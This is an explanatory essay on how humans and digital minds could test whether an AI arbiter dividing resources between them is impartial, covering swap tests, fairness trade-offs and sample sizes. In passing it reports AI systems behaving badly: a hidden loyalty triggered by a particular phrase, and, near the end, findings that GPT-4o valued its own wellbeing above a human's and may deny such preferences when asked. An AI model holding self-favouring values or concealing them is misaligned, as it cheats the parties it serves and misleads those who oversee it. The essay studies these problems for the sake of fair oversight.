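# How Human and Digital Parties Could Check That an AI Arbiter Is Impartial

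## The dispute, the arbiter and what each side can see

An AI arbiter is an AI system whose rulings the parties to a dispute have agreed to accept. In the dispute here, humans and digital minds both claim energy, computing hardware, land or public money, and the arbiter decides how much each gets. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests that matter morally. Nobody has yet had to settle such a dispute. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical and says present AI systems would matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that is not obvious.

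Researchers disagree about what a computer system would need to qualify as a digital party. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, require a capacity for subjective experience. Shiller uses traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system that feels nothing could still be a person with valid claims if it has a sense of justice and a conception of what is good for it. Each definition would admit a different set of claimants to the dispute.

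### Why the claims could conflict

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025. The median respondent put the chance that someone creates a digital mind at 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Respondents were also asked to suppose that the first one arrives by 2040. Their median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Shiller uses consumer demand and chip supply to estimate that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

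Large numbers of digital minds would by themselves strain existing ways of sharing resources, and so would differences in what each mind can do with a given resource. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A digital mind might become one by running thousands of times faster than a brain, which would fit many years of experience into one calendar year, or by having pleasures that boredom does not wear down. It might also need very little energy to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, so anyone who counts months of life equally has a strong reason to give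 it to the digital minds.

The conflict between humans and digital minds does not depend on extreme super-beneficiaries, which most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted would matter soon. Asked what share of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, respondents gave a median of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. But software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom show that if every mind receives the same universal basic income, a fast-growing digital population drives the payment below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spends money wherever it does the most good, it buys a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Voting has the same problem, since digital minds could soon form a large majority.

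Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both sides well, and they compare three policies:

- all resources go to humans;
- all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, would find the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. An ordinary human might find it more than 90% as good as the first, because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that even a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed everything humans own today. These percentages are illustrative judgements, and the human one depends entirely on the forecast of such wealth.

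The example does not fix the human share. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the comparison and tentatively suggest some minimum claims for humanity. One is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total. Another, for which they think the case is weaker, is around 10% for existing humanity as a whole. The second figure is more than ten thousand times the first, so an arbiter that picked a number between them could favour one side enormously without its ruling looking absurd.

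### What the arbiter would decide, and why each side would suspect it

Even parties who had agreed on a formula would need rulings on how to apply it, including how to count minds. Shiller considers a single model on a single cluster of chips that keeps up conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and counts a hundred minds, one for each relationship. Counting models instead would give one, so if shares are allotted per head, the choice of rule changes the claim a hundredfold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself and merge again at will.

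The arbiter would also hear disputes over whether someone has broken an agreement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that trustworthy AI could rule neutrally on disputed facts, and so make possible treaties that now fail because nobody can say clearly what would count as a breach. They also discuss "treaty bots", AIs built to carry out an agreement. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider a related case, in which the law must weigh human safety against the rights of AI persons. They propose that a trusted AI without the status of a person should monitor AI persons and suspend any who show signs of danger, and that a board of humans and AI persons should then review each suspension. Their proposal concerns safety rather than the division of resources, but it has the same weakness, because everyone on the board and the suspended party need some reason to trust the monitor.

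The human side would first notice that the arbiter is itself an AI. It may share its design or training data with the digital party, and it may even be a digital mind that benefits whenever digital minds win. Choosing an arbiter that is not a person, as Alexander and Simon do for their monitor, would remove that stake, but the arbiter and the digital party could still reason alike because of any design or training they share.

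The digital side would notice who built the arbiter. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade (the median share was 65%), so one firm might train the arbiter, own the hardware the digital party runs on and earn money from that party's work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman described a present-day version of this worry, in which someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI. The builder's interests might also favour the digital side. A firm that rents out digital minds profits when they get more hardware, which would give ordinary citizens as much cause for suspicion as the digital side.

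These worries are about impartiality, which differs from accuracy. Suppose an arbiter has to estimate how much electricity a town and a cluster of digital minds each need, and its estimates are off by 20%, too high as often as too low for both. Its rulings are poor, but neither side can expect to gain from the errors. If another arbiter estimated every quantity correctly but decided every close call in favor of the humans, the digital side would still have a legitimate complaint.

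An impartial arbiter may also lack the right to rule. Alexander and Simon list five elements of due process: an impartial decision-maker, notice, a hearing, a reasoned decision and an appeal. An arbiter could treat both sides alike while denying them the other four. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary digital mind, Emma, who cannot vote, own property or enter a contract of her own accord. If a party in Emma's position consents to an arbiter, that consent may mean little, even if the arbiter rules impartially. The discussion below covers only impartiality.

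### Weights, training history and levels of access

A language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, turns the text of a question into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a score for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. These calculations use other numbers, called weights, which the model learns in training and which determine how it responds. During training, software compares the model's output with a target or a rating and adjusts the weights in whatever direction would have improved the result. Any leaning towards one party is spread through the weights rather than written by a programmer as a rule about who should win, so a reader who opens the file sees only numbers.

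The training history is everything that produced the weights: the data, the code, the feedback and the random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. It matters because it contains the causes of any leaning, and the finished weights do not list them. For example, a developer might have included thousands of sample rulings that favour humans, or might have paid raters who disliked rulings for the other side.

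*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into levels. With black-box access, a party can put cases to the arbiter and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. With white-box access, the party can examine the weights and the internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on a case, and can train the model further to see what behaviour emerges.

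An auditor with white-box access can see the model's weights and source code but typically not its training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A party could therefore hold the complete weights and know almost nothing about how they were produced. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists access to data, code and logs separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which an outsider can run any test it likes on the model but never takes away a copy.

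Outside evaluators of today's commercial models get much less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Both were assessing the model's safety, not its fairness between two parties, so the comparison shows only how access works at present. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access is at the developer's discretion. If the developer belonged to one side of a dispute, the other side would need its opponent's permission to examine the arbiter.

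Neither side is a single observer. The table sets out the likely position of four parties, three of them human.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the arbiter | Weights, internal activity, training history | Run any test; retrain or alter the arbiter | Others have reason to doubt its reports |
| Government without the weights | Answers, and whatever records the developer discloses | Put many cases; hire experts; require or negotiate tests on the developer's machines | It may be unable to confirm that the records are complete |
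| Ordinary citizen | Answers and published findings | Put a few cases and compare the rulings | Little time and no training in reading models |
| Digital party on someone else's hardware | Answers, if its host lets it connect | Analyse them quickly, perhaps with many copies at work | The host can pause it, alter it or cut it off |

The litigant in the last row is unusually exposed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that by default digital people will have no legally protected rights. Bostrom and Shulman note that whoever controls a computer could imprison, copy or manipulate the minds inside it without anyone outside noticing. They add that exact copies would let an experimenter search for a mind's psychological weaknesses and then use them on every other copy. A host could likewise present different arbiters to copies of the digital party until it found a biased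 one that they accepted. An outsider would therefore want to know who had been running the hardware before relying on the digital party's statement that it was satisfied with the arbiter.

### Access without skill, and skill without access

The table mostly records who can see what, not who can understand it. Alexander and Simon describe the science of reading a model's internals as still in its infancy, so the humans who hold an arbiter's weights may be unable to say why it ruled as it did. A digital party might understand the same weights far better if it had access to them. Similarly, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an artificial person trained on an immense body of human writing can plausibly reason about the human standpoint better than humans can reason about its standpoint. Their claim is about points of view, so extending it to weights is a guess, though a reasonable one for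 a mind that works faster than any human and knows more fields.

The two gaps call for different remedies. A party that lacks access needs the weights, or at least a way to run tests on them, but receiving the weights does not help a party that lacks the skill to interpret them. Shulman says most voters could not understand the source code and "hundreds of gigabytes of neural network weights" if they were given them. Equal access might even increase a skilled party's advantage, because that party could use the weights to work out which arguments or phrasings sway the arbiter in its favor.

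Shulman's hard case in the 80,000 Hours interview combines both gaps. He expects the problem to be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, because every party can then train its own systems from textbook knowledge and consult them. It is harder earlier, when one state or company is well ahead. The party that is behind is considering a deal, perhaps one that sets safety standards and shares the proceeds of AI, but it cannot assess the leader's system on its own. The leader could help by handing over the weights, but it has good reason to keep them because they give it much of its bargaining power. Shulman has rival states and companies in mind. Between humans and digital minds, the leader would at first most likely be a human developer, and later it might be a digital party that had begun to build its own systems.

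If the leader did give way, the other side would still have to search what it received. Shulman compares this to checking Windows for weaknesses planted for the CIA. Russian or Chinese specialists might find one, which would be enough to end their trust, but they could not be sure of finding them all. An arbiter could likewise have a hidden loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to favour one party, which might affect its decisions only when a particular phrase appears in a case.

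Bostrom and Shulman point out that even if experts with full access were satisfied that the arbiter was impartial, it may still be hard to persuade others to trust that finding enough to let the AI's stated opinion settle a controversial question. Shulman's examples are the age of the Earth and the safety of COVID vaccines. Scientists of every political persuasion agree on these, but much of the public either cannot tell that they agree or does not see why their agreement should be reliable. Trusted intermediaries might help to some extent. But most of the people and digital minds who must live with a ruling on resources will not have examined the arbiter themselves, and if a method convinces only those who did, everyone else has to take their report on trust.

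## What impartiality means when the parties differ, and how many cases it takes to test

An arbiter is impartial if its ruling on a claim does not depend on which side makes the claim. Take a dispute over a fixed supply of electricity and call it case x. Let s(x) be the share that the arbiter awards to the human side, which leaves 1 − s(x) for the digital side. Now write a second case, x', that is the same except that the sides have exchanged claims. The humans ask for what the digital minds asked for, on the same grounds, and the digital minds ask for what the humans did. If the arbiter is impartial, each claim earns the same share whoever makes it, so

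s(x) + s(x') = 1.

When the sum differs from 1, the bias toward humans is

(s(x) + s(x') − 1) / 2.

To run a swap test, we put both versions to the arbiter and calculate this number. Suppose the arbiter awards the humans 0.62 in x and 0.46 in x'. The sum is 1.08, which is 0.08 above 1, so the bias is half of that, or 0.04. We divide by two because a bonus for being human raises the human share in both rulings. Here the claim that the humans make in x earns 0.58 on its merits, the other claim earns 0.42, and the humans get an extra 0.04 with either. Nobody could work out the bias from the 0.62 alone, because the humans might just have had a stronger claim. A negative result would mean a bias toward the digital side.

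Opposite biases can cancel out in an average over many pairs. If an arbiter gave humans an extra 0.10 in disputes over land and the digital side an extra 0.10 in disputes over computing hardware, its average bias on an even mix of the two would be zero.

The formula can also make a serious loss look negligible. The compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour leaves humans 0.01% of resources. If an arbiter cut this to 0.005% but ruled correctly on the swapped case, the formula would give a bias of only −0.000025, even though the humans had lost half their share. Odds, meaning the human share divided by the digital share, are a better measure for lopsided cases. With an impartial arbiter, the odds in x multiplied by the odds in x' equal 1. In this example the product is about 0.5.

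### Sorting the differences between the parties

Whoever writes x' has to decide what the two sides exchange. The word "human" stays with the human side, and a need for 500 kilowatt-hours moves with the claim. But humans and digital minds also differ in how much they benefit from a unit of energy, how many of them there are, what they are made of and how they came to exist. The tester must assign each of these differences either to the claim, where it may legitimately change the ruling, or to the party, where it may not.

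Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles under which neither a party's material nor its origin would by itself change its moral status. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them. Their interests then matter equally for their own sake. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. An arbiter would violate the first principle if it gave a human more for having cells instead of chips, and the second if it did so because the human had parents instead of a manufacturer.

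Bostrom and Shulman list two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that a pet or a human baby has a higher status than its mental capacities alone would give it. Shelly Kagan holds that a being's status can also depend on what it might easily have been. On his view, a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. A lawyer for the human side could use either argument. The argument from relationships would also help some digital minds, since Bostrom and Shulman point out that people may have closer ties to an AI assistant or adviser than to human strangers far away.

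The two principles apply only to beings that are alike in function and experience, such as a person and a faithful emulation of that person's brain. Most digital minds might be nothing like that. Equal status also does not require equal shares. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient, who will benefit more, even though both patients have the same status. They add that unequal treatment can also be justified by promises, special obligations and practical needs, such as limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

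The number of copies is the hardest difference to classify. Each copy may have its own interests, which is a reason to count it, but a side that can copy itself could then enlarge its claim whenever it liked. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept a proposed rule for humans in similar circumstances. They imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would then probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to post a bond. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might make them share their voting power with their duplicates. Insofar as humans would accept such limits for themselves, similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable. This is also a swap test, but people apply it to a rule before any arbiter uses that rule.

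The result of a swap test can depend on whether a trait is assigned to the claim or to the party making it. For example, an arbiter might discount the claims of anyone who can copy themselves. If the tester treats copying as part of the claim, the swapped case x' describes humans who can copy themselves, the arbiter discounts their claim too, and the measured bias is zero. If the tester leaves the ability with the digital side in both versions, the same arbiter shows a bias toward humans. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the assignment before seeing any results.

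A label can also imply facts that the case doesn't state. Suppose both parties will stop functioning without power. An arbiter might favour the humans because they couldn't be revived, while a digital mind could resume from a saved copy. That would be a judgement about need, not a prejudice about what the parties are made of. The tester can remove the ambiguity by stating in both versions that neither party could be revived. But some swaps produce strange cases, such as ten thousand identical humans who run at a thousand times normal speed, and an arbiter's rulings on those may reveal little about how it would rule on real ones. Swaps therefore work best for facts that could be true of either party, but much of the dispute depends on facts that could be true of only one.

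### Two rules that pass the same test

Suppose 300 humans and 100 digital minds claim the same energy supply, and the arbiter gives every individual an equal share. The humans get 75%. If the numbers are swapped, so that there are 100 humans and 300 digital minds, the humans get 25%. The humans' two shares sum to 100%, so the bias is zero.

Now suppose the arbiter divides the energy in proportion to how much each side benefits from a unit of it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that supports one month of human life supports 120 months of digital life. If every month counts equally, the humans get 1/121 of the energy, or about 0.8%. After the exchange they get 99.2%, and the bias is again zero.

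Both arbiters pass the swap test perfectly, but the humans would much prefer equal shares and the digital minds would much prefer division by benefit. These preferences could change if the digital minds copied themselves. If there were 29,700 of them, equal shares would give the humans 1%. A swap test can detect unequal treatment under a rule, but it doesn't show which rule to choose. A developer who wanted one side to win could therefore use an impartial arbiter and choose a rule that favored that side.

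Bostrom and Shulman suggest that partisans may find it easier to support a neutral process before anyone knows whose views it will vindicate. With rules for dividing resources, that period could be short, because each side can work out its own share as soon as it knows how many minds there are and what they need.

### Error rates when valid claims are more common on one side

Once the parties have agreed on a rule, they could use the arbiter's record to compare its mistakes about each side. Either side might reasonably ask that the arbiter be equally reliable for both. Research on criminal justice shows that equal reliability has several meanings, which usually conflict.

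The research grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the rating was equally accurate for both groups, because the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both observations held. The two standards of fairness had to conflict because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

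Chouldechova's argument rests on an identity that applies equally to an arbiter that grants or refuses claims. For each side, let p be the proportion of its claims that are valid, v the proportion of its awards that it deserves, and m the proportion of its valid claims that the arbiter misses. The wrongful award rate, meaning the proportion of invalid claims that the arbiter grants, is then

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

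Suppose that 60% of the digital side's claims are valid, and 30% of the human side's claims are. (The argument is the same if these rates are swapped.) Suppose also that the arbiter seems even-handed because, for each side, 80% of the claims it upholds are valid and it rejects 20% of the valid claims. The table gives the results for 1,000 claims from each side.

| | Digital side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
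| Valid claims | 600 | 300 |
| Valid claims granted | 480 | 240 |
| Valid claims missed | 120 | 60 |
| Invalid claims | 400 | 700 |
| Invalid claims granted | 120 | 60 |
| Awards that are deserved | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongful award rate | 30% | about 8.6% |

An invalid claim from the digital side is about three and a half times as likely to succeed as one from the human side. The humans could object to this, and the digital side could answer that its awards are just as well founded as the humans'. An award is a benefit, so the side with more valid claims gains, whereas in the COMPAS case the group with the higher rate suffered because a high rating brought harsher treatment.

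The arbiter's designers could equalise the wrongful award rates, but only by giving up some other equality. To lower the digital side's rate to 8.6% while keeping 80% of that side's awards deserved, the arbiter would have to refuse about 77% of that side's valid claims. It could instead miss 20% of valid claims and grant 20% of invalid ones on both sides, but then the digital side would deserve 86% of its awards and the human side only 63%. Chouldechova thinks accepting this difference in the share of deserved awards may be best in at least some cases.

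Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for decision-makers that give each case a probability. Applied to an arbiter that estimates how likely a claim is to be valid, their three conditions are:

- calibration: of the claims that the arbiter rates 70% likely to be valid, 70% are valid on each side, and likewise for every other rating;
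- balance for valid claims: these get the same average rating on both sides;
- balance for invalid claims: these also get the same average rating on both sides.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the arbiter can predict perfectly or valid claims are equally common on both sides. They can hold approximately only if one of those two situations is approximately true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

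In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the decision-maker never sees which group a person belongs to. An arbiter that could not see which side had made a claim would pass every swap test, but it would still violate at least one of the three conditions whenever a larger share of one side's claims were valid and prediction was imperfect. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of favouritism unless the parties also know how often each side's claims are valid.

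More accurate rulings would reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) adds up the departures from calibration and from balance, with weights that depend on how the two groups overlap. If outcomes are yes-or-no and the predictor is calibrated for the population as a whole, the total equals the predictor's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups divide between the two outcomes. Halving an arbiter's mean squared error would therefore halve the total. In experiments on COMPAS and other standard datasets, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another.

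The impossibility result also need not carry over when an award can be any share of a resource from zero to one, and Elzayn and Goldin construct a case where it doesn't hold. In this dispute, the example would be an arbiter facing claims that deserve anything from 0 to 100%, evenly spread. The arbiter can tell only whether a claim deserves more than half, and it awards 75% if so and 25% if not. One side makes 90% of the stronger claims and 10% of the weaker ones, but within each half, what a claim deserves doesn't depend on which side made it. This arbiter meets the calibration and balance conditions for both sides. The example depends on the award jumping at the halfway point. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if awards never rise faster than what the claims deserve and one side's share of the claims moves steadily in one direction as claims get stronger.

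Another way around the impossibility result depends on the parties changing their behaviour. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) equalises error rates by adding randomness to a fixed score, then removes the remaining conflict by adjusting what people stand to gain or lose from the decision. A tribunal might try something similar with penalties for invalid claims, though a side facing heavier penalties than its opponent would surely object.

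A longer list of fairness statistics would not settle whether an arbiter is impartial. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ, the groups can match on every statistic in a finite list and still differ on another. A well-chosen list shrinks the largest difference that could remain, but in the worst case some difference remains. Humans and digital minds will certainly differ, so a disappointed party can always look for another statistic on which it did worse. That statistic would not prove bias, because Smola and Smola trace these differences to the data, not the algorithm, and some may be differences in need that ought to affect the ruling.

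All of these comparisons require knowing which claims were valid. Even in criminal justice, the records are imperfect. Chouldechova notes that researchers observe arrests, not offences, and that American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. A dispute over resources may not be followed by any event that shows who was right, so the parties would need a second, trusted judgement of each claim to count the arbiter's errors. A swap test avoids this problem because it compares the arbiter's rulings only with each other.

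### How many swapped pairs

A single swapped pair is weak evidence. An arbiter's rulings vary with small changes in wording, and a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the 0.04 in the opening example could be due to chance. Testers need enough pairs for chance differences to average out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that it takes to tell two models apart when both answer the same questions. It also works for one arbiter that rules on two versions of each case, if the bias estimate from each pair takes the place of the difference between the models' scores. Suppose these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the parties want to detect an average bias of 0.02. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the bias if it exists. The number of pairs is

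(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.02² ≈ 196.

Halving the size of the bias to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. Detecting a bias of 0.01 takes about 785 pairs, and detecting a bias of 0.005 takes about 3,140. If the parties test only 196 pairs and the true bias is 0.01, they will miss it about 71% of the time. A finding of "no significant bias" should therefore include its margin of error, which for 196 pairs is about 0.014 either way.

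The parties would also want separate results for disputes over land, energy, hardware and so on, because opposite biases in different kinds of dispute can cancel out in the combined result. Testing ten kinds of dispute would take about 1,960 pairs. With ten separate tests at the 5% level, a perfectly impartial arbiter would have a 40% chance of failing at least one, so the testers would need a stricter threshold for each test, which would require still more pairs.

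The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Miller found that when questions are related, the true standard error can be far larger than one calculated as if they were independent. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was about three times as large. If swapped pairs were related to the same degree, the parties would need about nine times as many, or roughly 1,800 instead of 196. Two hundred variations on one quarrel over a power station could easily be related in this way.

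Repeating each case and averaging the rulings reduces the randomness in the results, but not the variation between cases. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions. The parties also need to know how the arbiter rules at the temperature it will use in real cases.

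### Biases confined to rare cases

An arbiter's average bias can be close to zero even if it is badly biased in a few cases. The parties might instead define a failure, such as a pair showing a bias above 0.05 on repeated rulings, and ask how often failures happen. If the failure rate is r, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − r)^n, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) points out for a game rule that rarely comes into play. Setting that chance to 5% gives a failure rate of about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases of a side effect does not show that the treatment never causes it.

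After 3,000 tests without a failure, the parties can be 95% confident that the arbiter fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. If it hears a million cases a year, it could still make nearly a thousand biased rulings in that time. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

These figures assume that the parties fix the number of tests in advance. A party that checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good can mislead itself or others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows stopping at any time. It tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on each test that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is below some limit. The gambler tends to lose while the chance is above the limit, so large winnings are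 evidence that the chance has fallen below the limit.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of AI agents writing software, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Under the rule of three, 30 tests with no failures at all would give the same limit. This comparison comes from coding, not arbitration, but it suggests how quickly the number of tests needed rises when a system can fail in many different ways.

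The cases that matter most may be the least likely to appear in a random sample. Suppose there are 9,999 disputes over one unit of energy each and one dispute over 10,000 units. If an arbiter is impartial in the small disputes but gives humans an extra 0.10 of the energy in the large one, it moves 1,000 units to them, about 5% of everything at stake. Its average bias per case is only 0.00001. If one case in 10,000 is a large dispute, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests will include none. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act over many steps, makes the general point that a clean record limits risk "only through a model of what failures cost".

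Testing the important cases more heavily helps if the parties know which they are. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor with a fault that can occur only for inputs of 50 or more. Only one random test in 176 reaches that region, so a test drawn from inside it is 176 times as informative. For programs that use simple whole-number arithmetic, the paper's software finds such regions by following the branches in the code, and proves what it can about the rest without running tests there. A language model's weights contain no readable branches, so the parties would have to guess where a bias might be. They could reasonably start with the largest disputes, where 3,000 tests without a failure would indicate a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000.

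If a bias grows gradually, testers can look for it with fewer cases. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of likelier steps, a technique that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* traces back to 1951. Testers could measure how often the bias exceeds 0.01, then make small changes to those cases and measure how often it goes on to exceed 0.05. This approach would not work for a hidden loyalty that depends on a particular phrase, because the bias could be exactly zero in every case without the phrase.

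## Experiments that exchange the parties in hypothetical cases

Black-box access is enough to run a swap test on invented cases. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models in other settings. Some experiments change only a label in the question from human to AI, while others ask the model to choose between something human and something artificial. AI appears in them as a line of work, a forecaster, a writer or a being with its own welfare. Only the last is close to the position of a digital mind that claims resources.

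### AI as a job, a forecaster and a writer

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, used 495 pairs of American jobs, each with one AI job and one non-AI job in the same occupation, industry, state, year and pay level. They asked 11 models to estimate the salary for each set of job details, once under the AI title and once under the other title. The AI title raised the estimate by about 10%. Official records show that the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

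Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models 100 questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what business to start, and had each model rank five suggestions. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list, so this result alone does not show bias. A third experiment compared the models' estimates with official figures. The models overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. But the people who hold AI jobs and AI degrees are human, so an arbiter with the same habit might overvalue any claim that mentioned AI, including one from a human engineer who wanted more computing hardware.

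Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* that the direction of a bias can depend on how the researcher asks. They asked eight models from 2024 to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm, from 1 to 100, with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model's average rating was higher for the human experts, by 5 to 31 points.

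Bo and colleagues then showed the same models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one forecaster. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials. A model that used only the records would have bet on the human and the algorithm equally often. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm in 70% of trials. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and otherwise chose neither. In a control experiment that called both forecasters algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

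A questionnaire about an arbiter's attitudes could therefore suggest the opposite of its actual bias. An arbiter that rates humans higher when asked about them might still rule against them when deciding a case.

The results changed when Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The bets followed the forecasters' records much more closely, and the remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. The average gap in trust ratings had shrunk to almost nothing, and all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would explain. Labels also affected the 2024 models' trust ratings, which were lower for an "LLM agent" than for an "algorithm" and higher for an "expert algorithm". In a dispute over resources, a party might therefore gain something just because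 the case file calls it a "digital mind" instead of an "AI system".

An arbiter would also read what each side submits, and a digital party would presumably write its own submissions. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI writing has an advantage with AI readers. The study paired human and AI descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and asked models to choose between the items described. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the results from the published data. Given a human's product description and GPT-4's, the five models chose GPT-4's between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

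The comparison with human judges matters because the AI descriptions might be better. In the preprint, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported that the human judges were a small group of research assistants who also preferred GPT-4's versions of the paper abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time. The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for products than for papers.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have been responding to style rather than recognising an AI author. Experiments with labelled texts have found the reverse effect, with models rating a text lower when its label attributes it to an AI. If the models are responding to style, a human who asks a language model to draft a submission could get the same advantage as a digital mind. The parties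 could reduce that advantage by having one clerk, human or AI, rewrite both submissions in the same style.

### Trading AI welfare against human welfare

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to a dispute between human and digital parties by asking models to choose between outcomes that affected the wellbeing of humans and of AIs. Each question described two states of the world, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked every question twice, with the two states in each order.

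From many such choices they estimated how much a model values different amounts of each good, such as years of healthy life for a particular person or AI. They fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the amount, and a and b are numbers that they estimated separately for each good. The exchange rate between two goods comes from the amounts at which their curves are equal. On this measure GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It also valued lives in some countries far above lives in others, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when someone asks about it directly.

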